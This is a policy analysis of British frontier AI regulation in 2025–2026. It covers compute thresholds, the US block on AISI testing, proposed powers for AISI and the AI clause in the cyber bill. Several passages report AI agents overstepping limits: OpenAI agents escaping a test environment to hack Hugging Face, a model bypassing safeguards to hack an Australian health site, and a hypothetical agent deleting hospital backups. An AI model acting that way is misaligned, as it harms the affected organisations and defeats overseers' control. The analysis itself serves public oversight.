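If Britain had copied US federal policy between January 2025 and June 2026, it would have had no threshold. Since then, it would have had to adopt the capability criterion in Trump's 2026 order, which depends on the National Security Agency's classified cyber tests. Britain could not easily put that test in a statute. Parliament could apply British law to any model the agency's director designates, but an American official would then decide which models the law covers, on evidence that Parliament and the developer might not be able to see. The tests concern hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at breaking into computers might not be covered.

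Some US states, including California, have set their own thresholds in law. A British bill could adopt California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. The leading American companies already have to work out whether they meet these thresholds, so the British duty would require little extra calculation. However, adopting them would align Britain with a state government rather than with the federal administration whose goodwill ministers wanted.

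Vallance named the EU as well as the United States, but the EU's compute threshold is a tenth of California's, so a British threshold cannot match both. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took a little under 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, is above the EU threshold and below California's.

- At 10^25, Britain would cover every model that California counts as frontier, together with smaller ones that have no equivalent duty there.
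- At 10^26, Britain would cover only models that the EU already presumes to carry systemic risk, and would leave some European cases alone.
- At a figure between the two, a company would have a third line to check, which is the bespoke rule that Vallance wanted to avoid.

The higher figure better fits Labour's promise to regulate a handful of companies, and any developer it covered would already have European duties if it sold its model in Europe. Alignment also depends on the duties above the threshold. If these differed, a developer would still have to write a different risk assessment for each government, which would take far more work than estimating its compute again.

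The agreement of September 2025 points towards shared tests instead. If AISI and CAISI agreed on common ways to measure a model's abilities, a British law could use them as its capability criterion, and a developer might need only one set of evaluations. This would depend on AISI having access to the models, and in September 2026 the US government showed that it could interfere with this access.

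### The American block on testing

Anthropic had always let AISI examine its new models before release, under their voluntary arrangements, until it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without doing so. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access. AISI had, however, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports both points.

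Later that month *Politico* reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior American official said that Washington wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". This is hard to reconcile with the testing of GPT-6 Astra, unless American officials had finished testing that model first.

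A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. British officials played down the request's effect. It is less clear whether the request explains the case of Mythos 5.1. Mint's account suggests that Anthropic was complying with it, but Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation.

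The request resembles the 30 days of early federal access in Trump's executive order of June 2026. If a company planned to launch a model 30 days after finishing it and the US government used all 30 days, AISI would receive the model on launch day. AISI could still study it, but too late for the company to fix any faults before release.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes's *White House releases 'Accord' between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Like the Seoul commitments, it applies to the companies that signed, so it needs no threshold to determine whom it covers. A British government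 that wanted to align with Washington in the autumn of 2026 could therefore have copied these voluntary commitments, but there was no federal statute to follow.

The block had ended by 12 October, when Kanishka Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* cites a *Telegraph* report that the White House reversed its position after Narayan lobbied for the change. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles where ministers and technology executives held talks.

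The announcement left some doubt about how much access had been restored. *Politico*'s report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, but the only model Narayan named belongs to Google. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list the others and that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. Infosecurity Magazine describes the earlier policy more broadly, as a block on all testing bodies outside the United States.

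When Bloomberg asked how durable the new arrangement was, Narayan replied that a country relying on other people's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how long any settlement would last, but he was confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models. AISI is the best funded institute of its kind, which gives American officials who want to know what a model can do some reason to let it run tests. The Associated Press (2026) puts the American centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's.

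### Burnham's guardrails and the Manchester Compact

At the United Nations General Assembly in September, Andy Burnham offered Britain as an "honest broker" to help countries agree on one set of principles and standards for frontier AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Burnham kept to the plan, and on 30 November he told the Liaison Committee of Commons select committee chairs that AI was approaching a "tipping point" at which it might develop further with little or no human involvement. AISI had advised him that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to control them, but said it was highly uncertain about the pace.

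He proposed four guardrails, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good, in medicine and science for example, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

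Burnham wants G20 members to adopt the guardrails as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the group. AISI is to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked companies to work with AISI on independent evaluation.

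His plans for domestic legislation were narrower. Downing Street's account includes a commitment to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill but doesn't mention a separate bill for frontier developers. He asked the companies to be transparent, although Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules for them.

The guardrails do not identify the developers who would have to report incidents or admit independent experts. The compact would need to define them, and G20 governments may find it easier to agree on something like the Bletchley wording, which contains no number, than on a FLOP threshold. A relative definition would let every government sign and then apply the standard in its own way. If Parliament later turned the compact into law, it would have to set the threshold itself.

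There is a good argument for trying the G20 first. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, and both countries are members. A rule their governments accepted would bind the companies where they train their models, which a British statute could do only with difficulty. But the United States would have to agree. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and Burnham's plan gives him no new reason to change his mind.

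The Manchester summit will take place more than three years after Labour won the election on a promise of binding rules. A bill that waited for the compact would have less than two years to pass before the current parliament has to end in 2029. At the fourfold annual growth that Ritchie and colleagues reported, the training compute of the most capable models would rise roughly fiftyfold between January 2025, when ministers promised to consult, and the summit. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP that was suitable in January 2025 would need to be about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by the summit to cover the same few developers.

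### Delayed releases and withdrawn access

Opponents of a British law argue that the country needs the best models quickly and that regulation delays their arrival. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that Britain has no general-purpose model developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. She adds that defenders need frontier models to find software flaws as fast as attackers do. As an example, she cites a flaw that somebody had just discovered with OpenAI's tools in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate is behind about 70% of websites.

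Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had already delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the United Kingdom and 11% in the EU. The centre used releases in the United States as its baseline.

Smith attributes the delays to regulatory friction, but the British figure cannot show what a frontier AI law would do, because Britain did not have one. Companies may have hesitated over other British laws, or launched in their largest market first for commercial reasons. The American government can also delay releases in Britain. Earlier in 2026, according to Bloomberg, it stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

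The difference between the two figures is more useful. If Britain resembles what the EU would be like with lighter rules, the heavier rules delay or prevent about four releases in every hundred. This estimate is rough because the AI Act is only one of the EU's digital laws, and a company that treats Europe as one market may hold a model back from Britain because of EU rules. The percentages also count a two-week delay the same as a refusal to release, although a refusal would hurt British users much more.

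Critics also cite the costs of the AI Act. In the Lords debate of November 2025, a peer who advises small AI firms told the minister that the Act had contributed to a 20% decline in new AI companies in the EU, and could cost a firm up to €500,000 a year for each high-risk system. The minister called this "an extremely good point". But the Act's duties for high-risk systems depend on uses such as recruitment, and apply however much compute went into the model. A British law limited to models above 10^26 FLOP would not impose those duties on small firms. It would affect a few releases by very large companies, which are the releases British customers most want on time. A duty to report would delay them far less than a requirement to get approval.

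Supporters of legislation answer that voluntary arrangements fail too. Viscount Colville, a crossbench peer, complained in July 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 without the document on safety testing it had promised. The events of September 2026 gave them a stronger example, because AISI lost access to at least one model even though the British side had broken no agreement. Some British politicians pressed Burnham for stricter rules on American developers. In November, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay proposing principles for AI legislation, including audits and independent evaluators.

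A statute would not have removed the conflict. If British law had required Anthropic to hand over Mythos 5.1 while Washington asked it to wait, the company could not have done both. It might have obeyed British law, since the White House had reportedly made only a request, not a legal order. It might also have kept the model out of Britain, adding one more release to the 7%. The outcome depends on whether the company values the British market more than its own government's goodwill, and a law changes that calculation only if Parliament is willing to see some models arrive late.

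Australia, another American ally that depends on foreign models, has decided to take that risk. On 10 November 2026 its government announced mandatory safety and security requirements for frontier AI companies operating in the country. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents promptly, and a new regulator would enforce the rules. A parliamentary committee has since recommended giving evaluators "employee-like access" to the laboratories. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that none of this is law yet. The announcement shows that a close ally can propose binding rules while Trump opposes them, but the companies' response will only become clear once the rules are law.

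The Australian committee also suggested letting companies that train their models abroad meet the requirements through the international network of AI safety institutes, to which AISI belongs. If the Australian Parliament adopted the idea, a developer might satisfy Australian law by submitting its model to AISI in London, although it could still refuse to do so under British law.

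## Proposals to give the AI Security Institute legal powers

AISI has no legal right to examine any AI model. Developers let it test their models voluntarily and can stop. Since 2024 a minister, a think tank, several peers and two parliamentary committees have proposed changes to its status or to the law around it. Any plan that forces developers to give it access to their models has to identify those developers, and most of the proposals are vague about how. The clearest mention of training compute is in an amendment that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, tabled in the summer of 2026.

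### What the voluntary agreements cover

*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes AISI's main job as testing new types of model before and after release. A minister told the Lords that AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by November 2025, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Hansard).

AISI can run some tests without the developer's permission. It can download open-weight models and pay to use commercial ones after release. It needs the developer's help to test a model before release, while there is still time to correct faults, and to test it without the filters that block dangerous requests from ordinary customers. Some abilities may only show with the filters off.

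These arrangements need no definition of frontier AI because they apply only to the companies that accepted them. Any other company can stay out, whatever it has built. Even participating companies have not always cooperated fully. In 2024 a Commons committee raised concerns about reports that AISI could not get some developers' models for the tests agreed at Bletchley, according to Computer Weekly. Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* recounts that the committee also worried AISI might struggle to get models before release in future because it could not compel companies to provide them. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access first.

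AISI also cannot demand training records, make a company fix a fault, or delay a release. It has no authority over what a company does with a model inside its own laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face. The government responded with an "agentic AI incident response capability", a team to deal with such incidents after they happen.

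On 13 October 2026 Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told MPs that the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough", according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This is evidence that a developer will give up a product for safety reasons, but OpenAI chose the standard, judged the model against it and made the decision, and another company with the same results might have gone ahead. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* reported that MPs had called the hearing partly to consider whether firms should have to submit models to independent tests before release.

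### Statutory footing, access and regulation

People who want to "give AISI powers" may have quite different changes in mind.

Putting AISI on a statutory footing would fix its existence, purpose and governance in an Act of Parliament. At present ministers can rename it by announcement, as Peter Kyle did in 2025, and they could close it almost as easily. An Act could also make it answer to Parliament more reliably. In a letter of 7 September 2026, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) told AISI's director that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. Parliament could require an annual report and regular evidence from the director, but none of these changes would place obligations on developers.

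An access power would let AISI require a developer to hand over a model or documents, with a penalty for refusing. British aviation law already separates this kind of power from regulation. Inspectors from the Air Accidents Investigation Branch can demand wreckage and records, but the Civil Aviation Authority decides whether an airline may fly.

A regulator can also set or apply rules, decide whether a company has broken them, and punish the company or restrict its product.

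The proposals would have affected the release of Mythos 5.1 differently. Anthropic released the model without AISI testing it first, and could still have done so if AISI had only had a statutory footing. With an access power, AISI could have insisted on testing the model, but Anthropic could still have released it the next day unless the law also set a waiting period. A regulator could have ordered Anthropic to hold the model back from British customers until the tests were finished.

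Parliament could put AISI on a statutory footing without deciding which models count as frontier AI, because the Act would only be about AISI. An access power or a regulator needs a definition, because companies have to know whether the duty to open their models applies to them.

### Kyle's independent body and the Tony Blair Institute's advice

In November 2024 Kyle planned to make AISI an arm's-length body and the voluntary testing agreements binding. The government confirmed the change to AISI's status in January 2025. *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, from SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, says the statutory footing was meant to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. The duty to open a model to testing would therefore have come from the binding agreements, and AISI would have remained a partner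 rather than an enforcer.

This plan would have required the companies developing the most powerful models to cooperate, but ministers left the test for identifying those companies to a consultation they never held.

Two months before Kyle's announcement, a Tony Blair Institute paper advised ministers to make AISI an independent arm's-length body that concentrates on the science, and to resist calls to make it a regulator, according to the Oxford Internet Institute, two of whose researchers co-wrote the paper. The paper also opposed a new regulator for AI in general, because a new agency would take time to set up and might bring in inflexible rules too early. It preferred to give existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom, more money and expertise. Under this advice, no developer would have had to give AISI access to its models. The Tony Blair Institute's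 "dynamic composite thresholds" were for any binding duties Parliament might create elsewhere.

There is a good case for keeping AISI out of enforcement. A developer's engineers will probably talk more freely to visiting scientists than to inspectors who can fine the company. AISI also competes with the laboratories for researchers, many of whom would rather do research than prepare enforcement cases. Its evaluation methods are also new. The government said in 2023 that AISI's evaluations would not certify any system as safe, and results too uncertain to certify safety are weak grounds for penalties.

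However, candour is only useful if the developer takes part. The argument also suits the developers, some of whose staff contributed to the paper. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the time that Britain should use AISI to advance the science of AI safety and stressed that any new law would need to be flexible. By September 2026 he was calling for common safety standards for the industry and warning that the worst time to react to an exponential threat is "when it's too late". This was considerably more than scientific cooperation, though he was speaking to an American audience about American rules.

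### The amendments to the cyber bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates the rules that protect the computer systems of essential services, such as hospitals and electricity companies. When it reached the Lords in 2026, several peers tried to use it to give AISI legal functions. They tabled amendments for Grand Committee, where members do not vote and a single objection can stop an amendment. Peers mostly use this stage to get an answer from a minister.

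According to Mondaq, the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents prompted Lord Tarassenko, a crossbench peer and Oxford engineering professor, to propose three amendments linked to statutory powers for AISI. His amendment to clause 8, listed in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would require certain digital service providers to follow guidance from AISI and the data protection regulator when they manage the security risks of AI products they rely on.

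This duty depends on what service a company provides and whether it relies on AI, so the amendment needs no threshold. A cloud company that sorts customer complaints with a tiny model would have to follow the guidance, but a laboratory that trained the largest model in the world would not if it offered no such service. The amendment gives AISI no right to see a model. Mondaq also connects the other two amendments, 85 and 86, with AISI's powers, but does not describe a test for either.

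Under a much stronger proposal from Baroness Kidron, another crossbench peer, AI products that count as "relevant digital services" would have to be shown to be incapable of crossing certain "red lines". These include evading human shutdown, copying themselves without permission, carrying out sophisticated attacks on critical infrastructure, and helping hostile groups develop weapons for such attacks. AISI would have to assess and approve each product before its release in the United Kingdom. This would make AISI a licensing authority, the opposite of what the Tony Blair Institute had recommended.

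It is unclear which developers Kidron's clause would cover. The existing category of digital services consists of online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing, and she tabled a separate amendment to find out whether it includes generative AI. If Parliament added "an AI product or service" to the category, as that amendment would, the duty could reach a very large number of companies. The rules exempt firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million, although Kidron wanted AISI or the Information Commission to be able to bring in a small firm that posed a disproportionate risk. This company-size threshold is low. AISI took about two years to test its first 30 or so frontier models, so it could hardly approve every chatbot from every medium-sized software company.

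The clause also requires developers to prove that a model lacks an ability, which Pistillo and colleagues observed is far harder than showing that it has one. A compute threshold would at least reduce the number of products for which developers had to attempt this.

Of these amendments, Lord Clement-Jones's clause comes closest to an enforceable frontier AI law. It would give AISI the power to set safety standards for "certain frontier AI systems", inspect the systems and their developers' practices, and require remedial action, including suspending a service. Ministers would define "frontier AI system" in regulations and could base the definition on the computing power "used in training", what the system can do, or anything else they thought relevant.

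The last option is so broad that ministers could choose 10^26 FLOP, a set of hacking tests, a revenue figure or some combination of these. Parliament would be agreeing to regulate frontier AI without knowing which models the law would cover. This is defensible because thresholds in this field quickly become outdated, but a company could not tell from the Act whether AISI's inspectors had a right to enter its premises.

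A further condition would limit AISI's powers to systems whose capabilities pose a material risk to the networks behind essential activities, including a risk to national security or of catastrophic harm. Suppose ministers set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The model would be a frontier system, but AISI would have to show that its capabilities are dangerous before inspecting it, and AISI would need the inspection to find that out. The company could refuse and ask AISI for its evidence. It would be simpler to let compute alone trigger the right to inspect and to apply the risk condition only to orders that restrict a product. Compute would then serve as a first filter, as many of its supporters intend.

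The condition also leaves out some of the dangers that AISI studies. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen, unless the danger came through a network, because an amendment has to fit the subject of the bill.

### The reports of two parliamentary committees

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published its report on 14 September 2026. Its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, notes that existing law applies mainly when someone uses AI, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. No regulator can test a system before release or stop the release if the risk is unacceptable.

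ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the committee wants a dedicated AI bill, a statutory basis for AISI, and a single independent regulator that would issue codes of practice and impose sanctions. Everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out checks, with heavier duties for more serious risks, and some uses, such as subliminal techniques, would be illegal.

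Legal duties under this plan depend on the level of risk, which for many of the committee's concerns has little to do with compute. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* lists discrimination, loss of privacy, and decisions that people cannot challenge because they do not know AI was involved. A small model that rejects job applicants can cause all of these. The committee also worried about systems beyond human control, citing OpenAI's July incident. That risk comes from the model itself, before anyone has chosen a use for it. A bill covering both kinds of risk would probably need two tests, as the EU's AI Act has.

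The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, formerly the Business and Trade Committee, published *Guardrails for Growth* on 18 November 2026. SCL reports that MPs found developers applying different safety thresholds and judging for themselves whether their systems met them. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit release, and suspend a service with uncontrollable risks.

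Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would provide technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Developers of "designated high-risk systems" would have to prove their safety claims and give meaningful access to independent evaluators, who need not come from AISI. The committee hopes that Britain can build an export industry in testing AI, so private firms might do much of the testing.

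"Designated" means that somebody would have to list the systems covered, and the law would need criteria for listing them. The committee complains that Britain has no definitions of unacceptable harm and no risk thresholds. A risk threshold sets the point at which a developer must stop or add safeguards, as the companies' own thresholds do under the Seoul commitments. Even with such thresholds, a developer would still need to know whether it had to submit a new model.

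AISI runs potentially dangerous tests, so it would be awkward for it to be the only judge of whether such tests are safe. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI avoids this, an advantage that became clearer over the summer. *Artificial intelligence update*, a statement to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), named AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported incidents in which agents went beyond what their operators intended.

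Separating AISI from the regulator may not make developers much more candid. If AISI passes its findings to a regulator that can ban a product, a developer has much the same reason to be guarded as it would if AISI imposed the ban. Parliament could reduce this problem by limiting what AISI may pass on, perhaps to evidence of severe risk, but the regulator would then have to repeat some of the testing. The two bodies would also compete for the same few specialists.

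The table compares the proposals by who would have to open a model, and on what test.

| Proposal | Role of AISI | Who must open a model | Test of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyle, November 2024 | Independent body, still collaborative | Leading developers, under binding agreements | Left to a consultation that never took place |
| Tony Blair Institute, September 2024 | Independent scientific body | Nobody, to AISI | None needed for AISI |
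| Tarassenko, clause 8 amendment, 2026 | Issues guidance | Nobody | Type of digital service and use of AI |
| Kidron, 2026 | Approves products before release | Providers of AI products that count as digital services | Type of service and size of firm, then capabilities |
| Clement-Jones, 2026 | Sets standards, inspects, orders suspension | Developers and operators of frontier systems | Compute, capabilities or other matters in regulations, plus a material risk |
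| Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Statutory body beside a single regulator | Not specified by name or size | Level of risk |
| Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, November 2026 | Technical adviser to ministers and a separate regulator | Developers of designated high-risk systems | Designation |

### The government's reply in November 2026

Ministers were slow to answer the human rights committee. Privacy International complained in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline had passed with no commitments, and it joined others in writing to the Prime Minister and the AI minister. In its eventual response, the government did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory oversight body or a statutory basis for AISI, according to SCL. It said it would keep the current framework under review.

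This declines a new request and also drops a promise that the same party's ministers made in January 2025 to put AISI on a statutory footing. That change is the least demanding on the list and places no burden on any company.

SCL does not report the reasons in more detail, but ministers had explained their general position earlier in the year. In May, Narayan told the Commons that the government was relying on AISI's expertise, a growing industry that checks AI systems, and "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. Westminster Brief also reports that in June a minister told the Lords that existing regulators were best placed to know the risks in their own sectors.

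The argument for leaving AI to sector regulators is strong for a hospital diagnostic tool, because the medical regulator understands the harm better than a general AI regulator would. It is weaker for a model that can find and exploit software flaws, because no sector regulator has the staff or legal power to examine such a model before release. The Conservative government conceded much of this in February 2024, when it made its case for binding rules.

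Ministers have one new power to make AI rules without another Act. Rough notes that the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, and that they had not used this power by mid-October. Because it is aimed mainly at illegal content, it is an unlikely basis for inspecting a frontier developer. Ministers have also proposed their own clause on AI companies in the cyber bill.

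The November response does not answer *Guardrails for Growth*, which the business committee published that month. The government normally replies to select committee reports within two months, so a reply is due around mid-January 2027. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had asked ministers whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether they were considering statutory requirements.

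### What a power over training requires

The business committee's most ambitious proposal is to let the regulator pause training. To use this power, the regulator must know that a run is under way, and the law must already cover that run. Nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so a capability criterion alone cannot meet these conditions.

Compute can, if the law counts the right amount. Consider again the 90-day run on 100,000 chips.

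- If the law counts compute already used and the threshold is 10^26, the run is outside the law for the first 33 days.
- If the law counts planned compute, the developer knows before the first day that the run will reach 2.7 × 10^26 and that the regulator may intervene.

Under the first rule, which counts compute already used, the regulator would gain its power only after more than a third of the training was over. Clement-Jones's phrase "used in training" could produce this result, so ministers would have to include planned compute in the regulations to avoid it. His clause focuses on suspending a system's provision or deployment and does not mention pausing a training run. Counting planned compute only works if developers have to report their plans, as the EU requires.

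A regulator could instead estimate the new model's capabilities from tests of the company's previous model. Narayan told Parliament that, in AISI's tests, the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Suppose AISI tested the previous model five months before the run began, and the new one will be ready eight months after that test. On this trend, the new model should manage tasks about three times as long (2^(8/5) ≈ 3). This forecast is a useful warning, but it is uncertain because the most recent models had substantially exceeded the trend. There is also no reason to expect biological capabilities to follow the same curve.

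Testing the model at intervals during training would give better evidence. The regulator could let a run start and order a pause if testers found something alarming. But a large developer has many runs going at once, and testers need to know which to examine. The regulator could use planned compute to select the runs and the interim test results to decide whether to stop them.

The regulator might also designate companies, so that any developer with one high-risk model would have to report its next large training run. This would cover a company that expected a big improvement from a modest amount of compute, but not a newcomer. The regulator would have had no obvious reason to designate DeepSeek before its reasoning model appeared in January 2025, and that model was below both of the usual compute thresholds.

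A mistaken two-week pause of the example cluster would waste 33.6 million chip-hours, or about $67 million assuming $2 per chip-hour, unless the company could use the chips for something else. This is a reason to require only reports from everyone above a threshold, to allow a pause only on specific evidence, and to prefer a test that a developer can check before spending the money.

Most of these runs take place abroad, where a British regulator could not stop them, so its practical sanction would be to keep the finished model out of the British market. Clement-Jones, Kidron and the Conservative peer Baroness Harding proposed a more direct power. Their clause would let ministers order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in wide use, if it had contributed to a compromise of essential networks that posed a catastrophic risk. The clause has no compute threshold, and it could not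 prevent a dangerous run because it applies only after an emergency has begun.

The committee also wants power over testing, which is easier to define because a company evaluating a finished model already has a record of the compute used to build it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release, so the point-of-sale approval Kidron proposed would have come too late. A law could require secure test environments for any model above a published compute threshold, and the company would know before the first test whether the rule applied.

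## The AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Between the two committee reports of September and November 2026, ministers proposed their own AI clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already in the House of Lords. The clause concerns AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps and choose the steps themselves. It applies after something has gone wrong, so it sets coverage quite differently from a compute threshold.

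### Whom the bill regulates

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 (the NIS Regulations), which require providers of essential services to protect their computer systems and report serious incidents. A minister told the Lords in July 2026 that the rules cover operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and some digital service providers, according to Westminster Brief. Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that the bill adds data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and "critical suppliers" designated by a regulator. Regulated organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours or face tougher penalties, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

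These rules contain several numerical thresholds, but none is based on training compute. An electricity network comes under the NIS Regulations if its failure could cut off more than 250,000 customers. The bill as introduced covers data centres with at least one megawatt of capacity for computing equipment, or ten megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own business. One megawatt could run about 770 Nvidia H100 chips, assuming 1.3 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. At 35% utilisation, those chips would take about 14 months to perform 10^25 operations. The bill would therefore cover many data centres too small to train a frontier model. It covers them because hospitals and banks may depend on the computers inside.

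The rules also use company size, and exempt the smallest digital service providers. In February 2026, an MP pointed out that technology businesses do not fit this measure well. Kanishka Narayan agreed that size was not "a complete or perfect proxy" for risk, but told the committee that regulators could use the critical supplier power to bring in smaller firms (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting) Debate*, 2026). Conservative ministers had also called training compute an imperfect proxy, and the European Commission can designate smaller models for a similar reason.

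### How AI came into the bill

The government introduced the bill in the Commons on 12 November 2025. MPs passed it on 16 June 2026 and it went to the Lords the next day, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. MPs on both sides of the Commons had already tried to add provisions on AI.

In February the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should state whether a new type of failure had involved "autonomous or adaptive systems based on machine learning". His amendment (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026) included failures whose effects were prevented, so operators would have reported some near misses too.

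In June the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" for ministers to shut down a data centre, or the AI systems in it, during an emergency. The text in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment* defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or recommendations. An ordinary spam filter would probably meet this definition, which would be far too broad for a licensing law. The breadth matters less for an emergency power because a spam filter is unlikely to cause an emergency.

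In the July debate, the minister told peers that "we regulate only where we must". Several peers, including Lord Tarassenko, had tabled amendments to bring AI developers into the bill, but the government declined to do so in early September. On 7 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* that peers wanted emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems.

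The government changed its position over the next six weeks. On 12 October it announced that it would explore strengthening the bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI risks, and work out the details with Parliament, technical experts and operators, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). It tabled the AI clause on 19 October.

The hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July, to which many people trace the clause, is probably only part of the explanation, because ministers knew about the attack when they refused to extend the bill in September. Later that month it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government health statistics website, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. On 12 October, Narayan warned that a major attack on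 Britain, similar to a recent breach of Australian healthcare, was "likely, if not inevitable", ITPro reports.

The timing gave Parliament little opportunity to examine the clause. Ministers tabled it at the last stage at which peers could make substantial amendments, and Smith complained on 24 October that the following Monday was likely to be the only real chance to scrutinise it. MPs had finished their own line-by-line examination of the bill in February. They debated it again in late November, after the Lords had added the clause, but at that stage the Commons normally considers only the Lords' changes.

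The November debate left the clause's scope unclear. Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example of an incident it would cover, and he replied that he might have to write to her. Miller, the chief technology officer of HelmGuard, reports the exchange in an opinion article in *Cyber security*.

The bill had not become law by the start of December. On 30 November the government still planned to pass it, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026), and the next day IT Pro described it as "upcoming". Even after Royal Assent, many of its reforms will need secondary legislation before they take effect.

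### What triggers the power

The clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent causes an incident, according to Miller. This wording leaves out many attacks that involve AI. On 27 November a cyber-attack disrupted online services at the Department for Work and Pensions, and Burnham said that AI tools appeared to have enabled it. If the tools did what criminals directed them to do, nobody lost control of an agent. The department's main work of paying benefits and pensions is also outside the sectors that the NIS Regulations cover. The government has not identified the tools, so this assessment could change.

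The same applies to most of the attacks that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, has described since September. In these attacks, people combine AI models with ordinary hacking software to find and exploit known weaknesses faster and more cheaply. An energy company that suffered such an attack would report it under the bill's general rules, and the AI clause would add nothing.

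Loss of control is harder to identify when the agent belongs to the victim. Suppose a hospital tells an agent to free up storage space and it deletes the backup copies of patient records. The hospital could argue that the agent followed a careless instruction and never lost control. A regulator could answer that no reasonable person would have read the instruction that way. If ministers want the clause to cover this case, they should say so in the regulations, because the clause's wording alone does not make the answer obvious.

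Miller raises a related objection, that "you can't lose oversight you never had". A company that never monitored its agents might claim it had no oversight to lose. This weakness in the wording is probably small, because the trigger also includes loss of control, and an agent that breaks into a system its owner told it to leave alone is out of control whether or not anyone was watching. Ministers could fix the wording by covering an absence of oversight as well as a loss of it.

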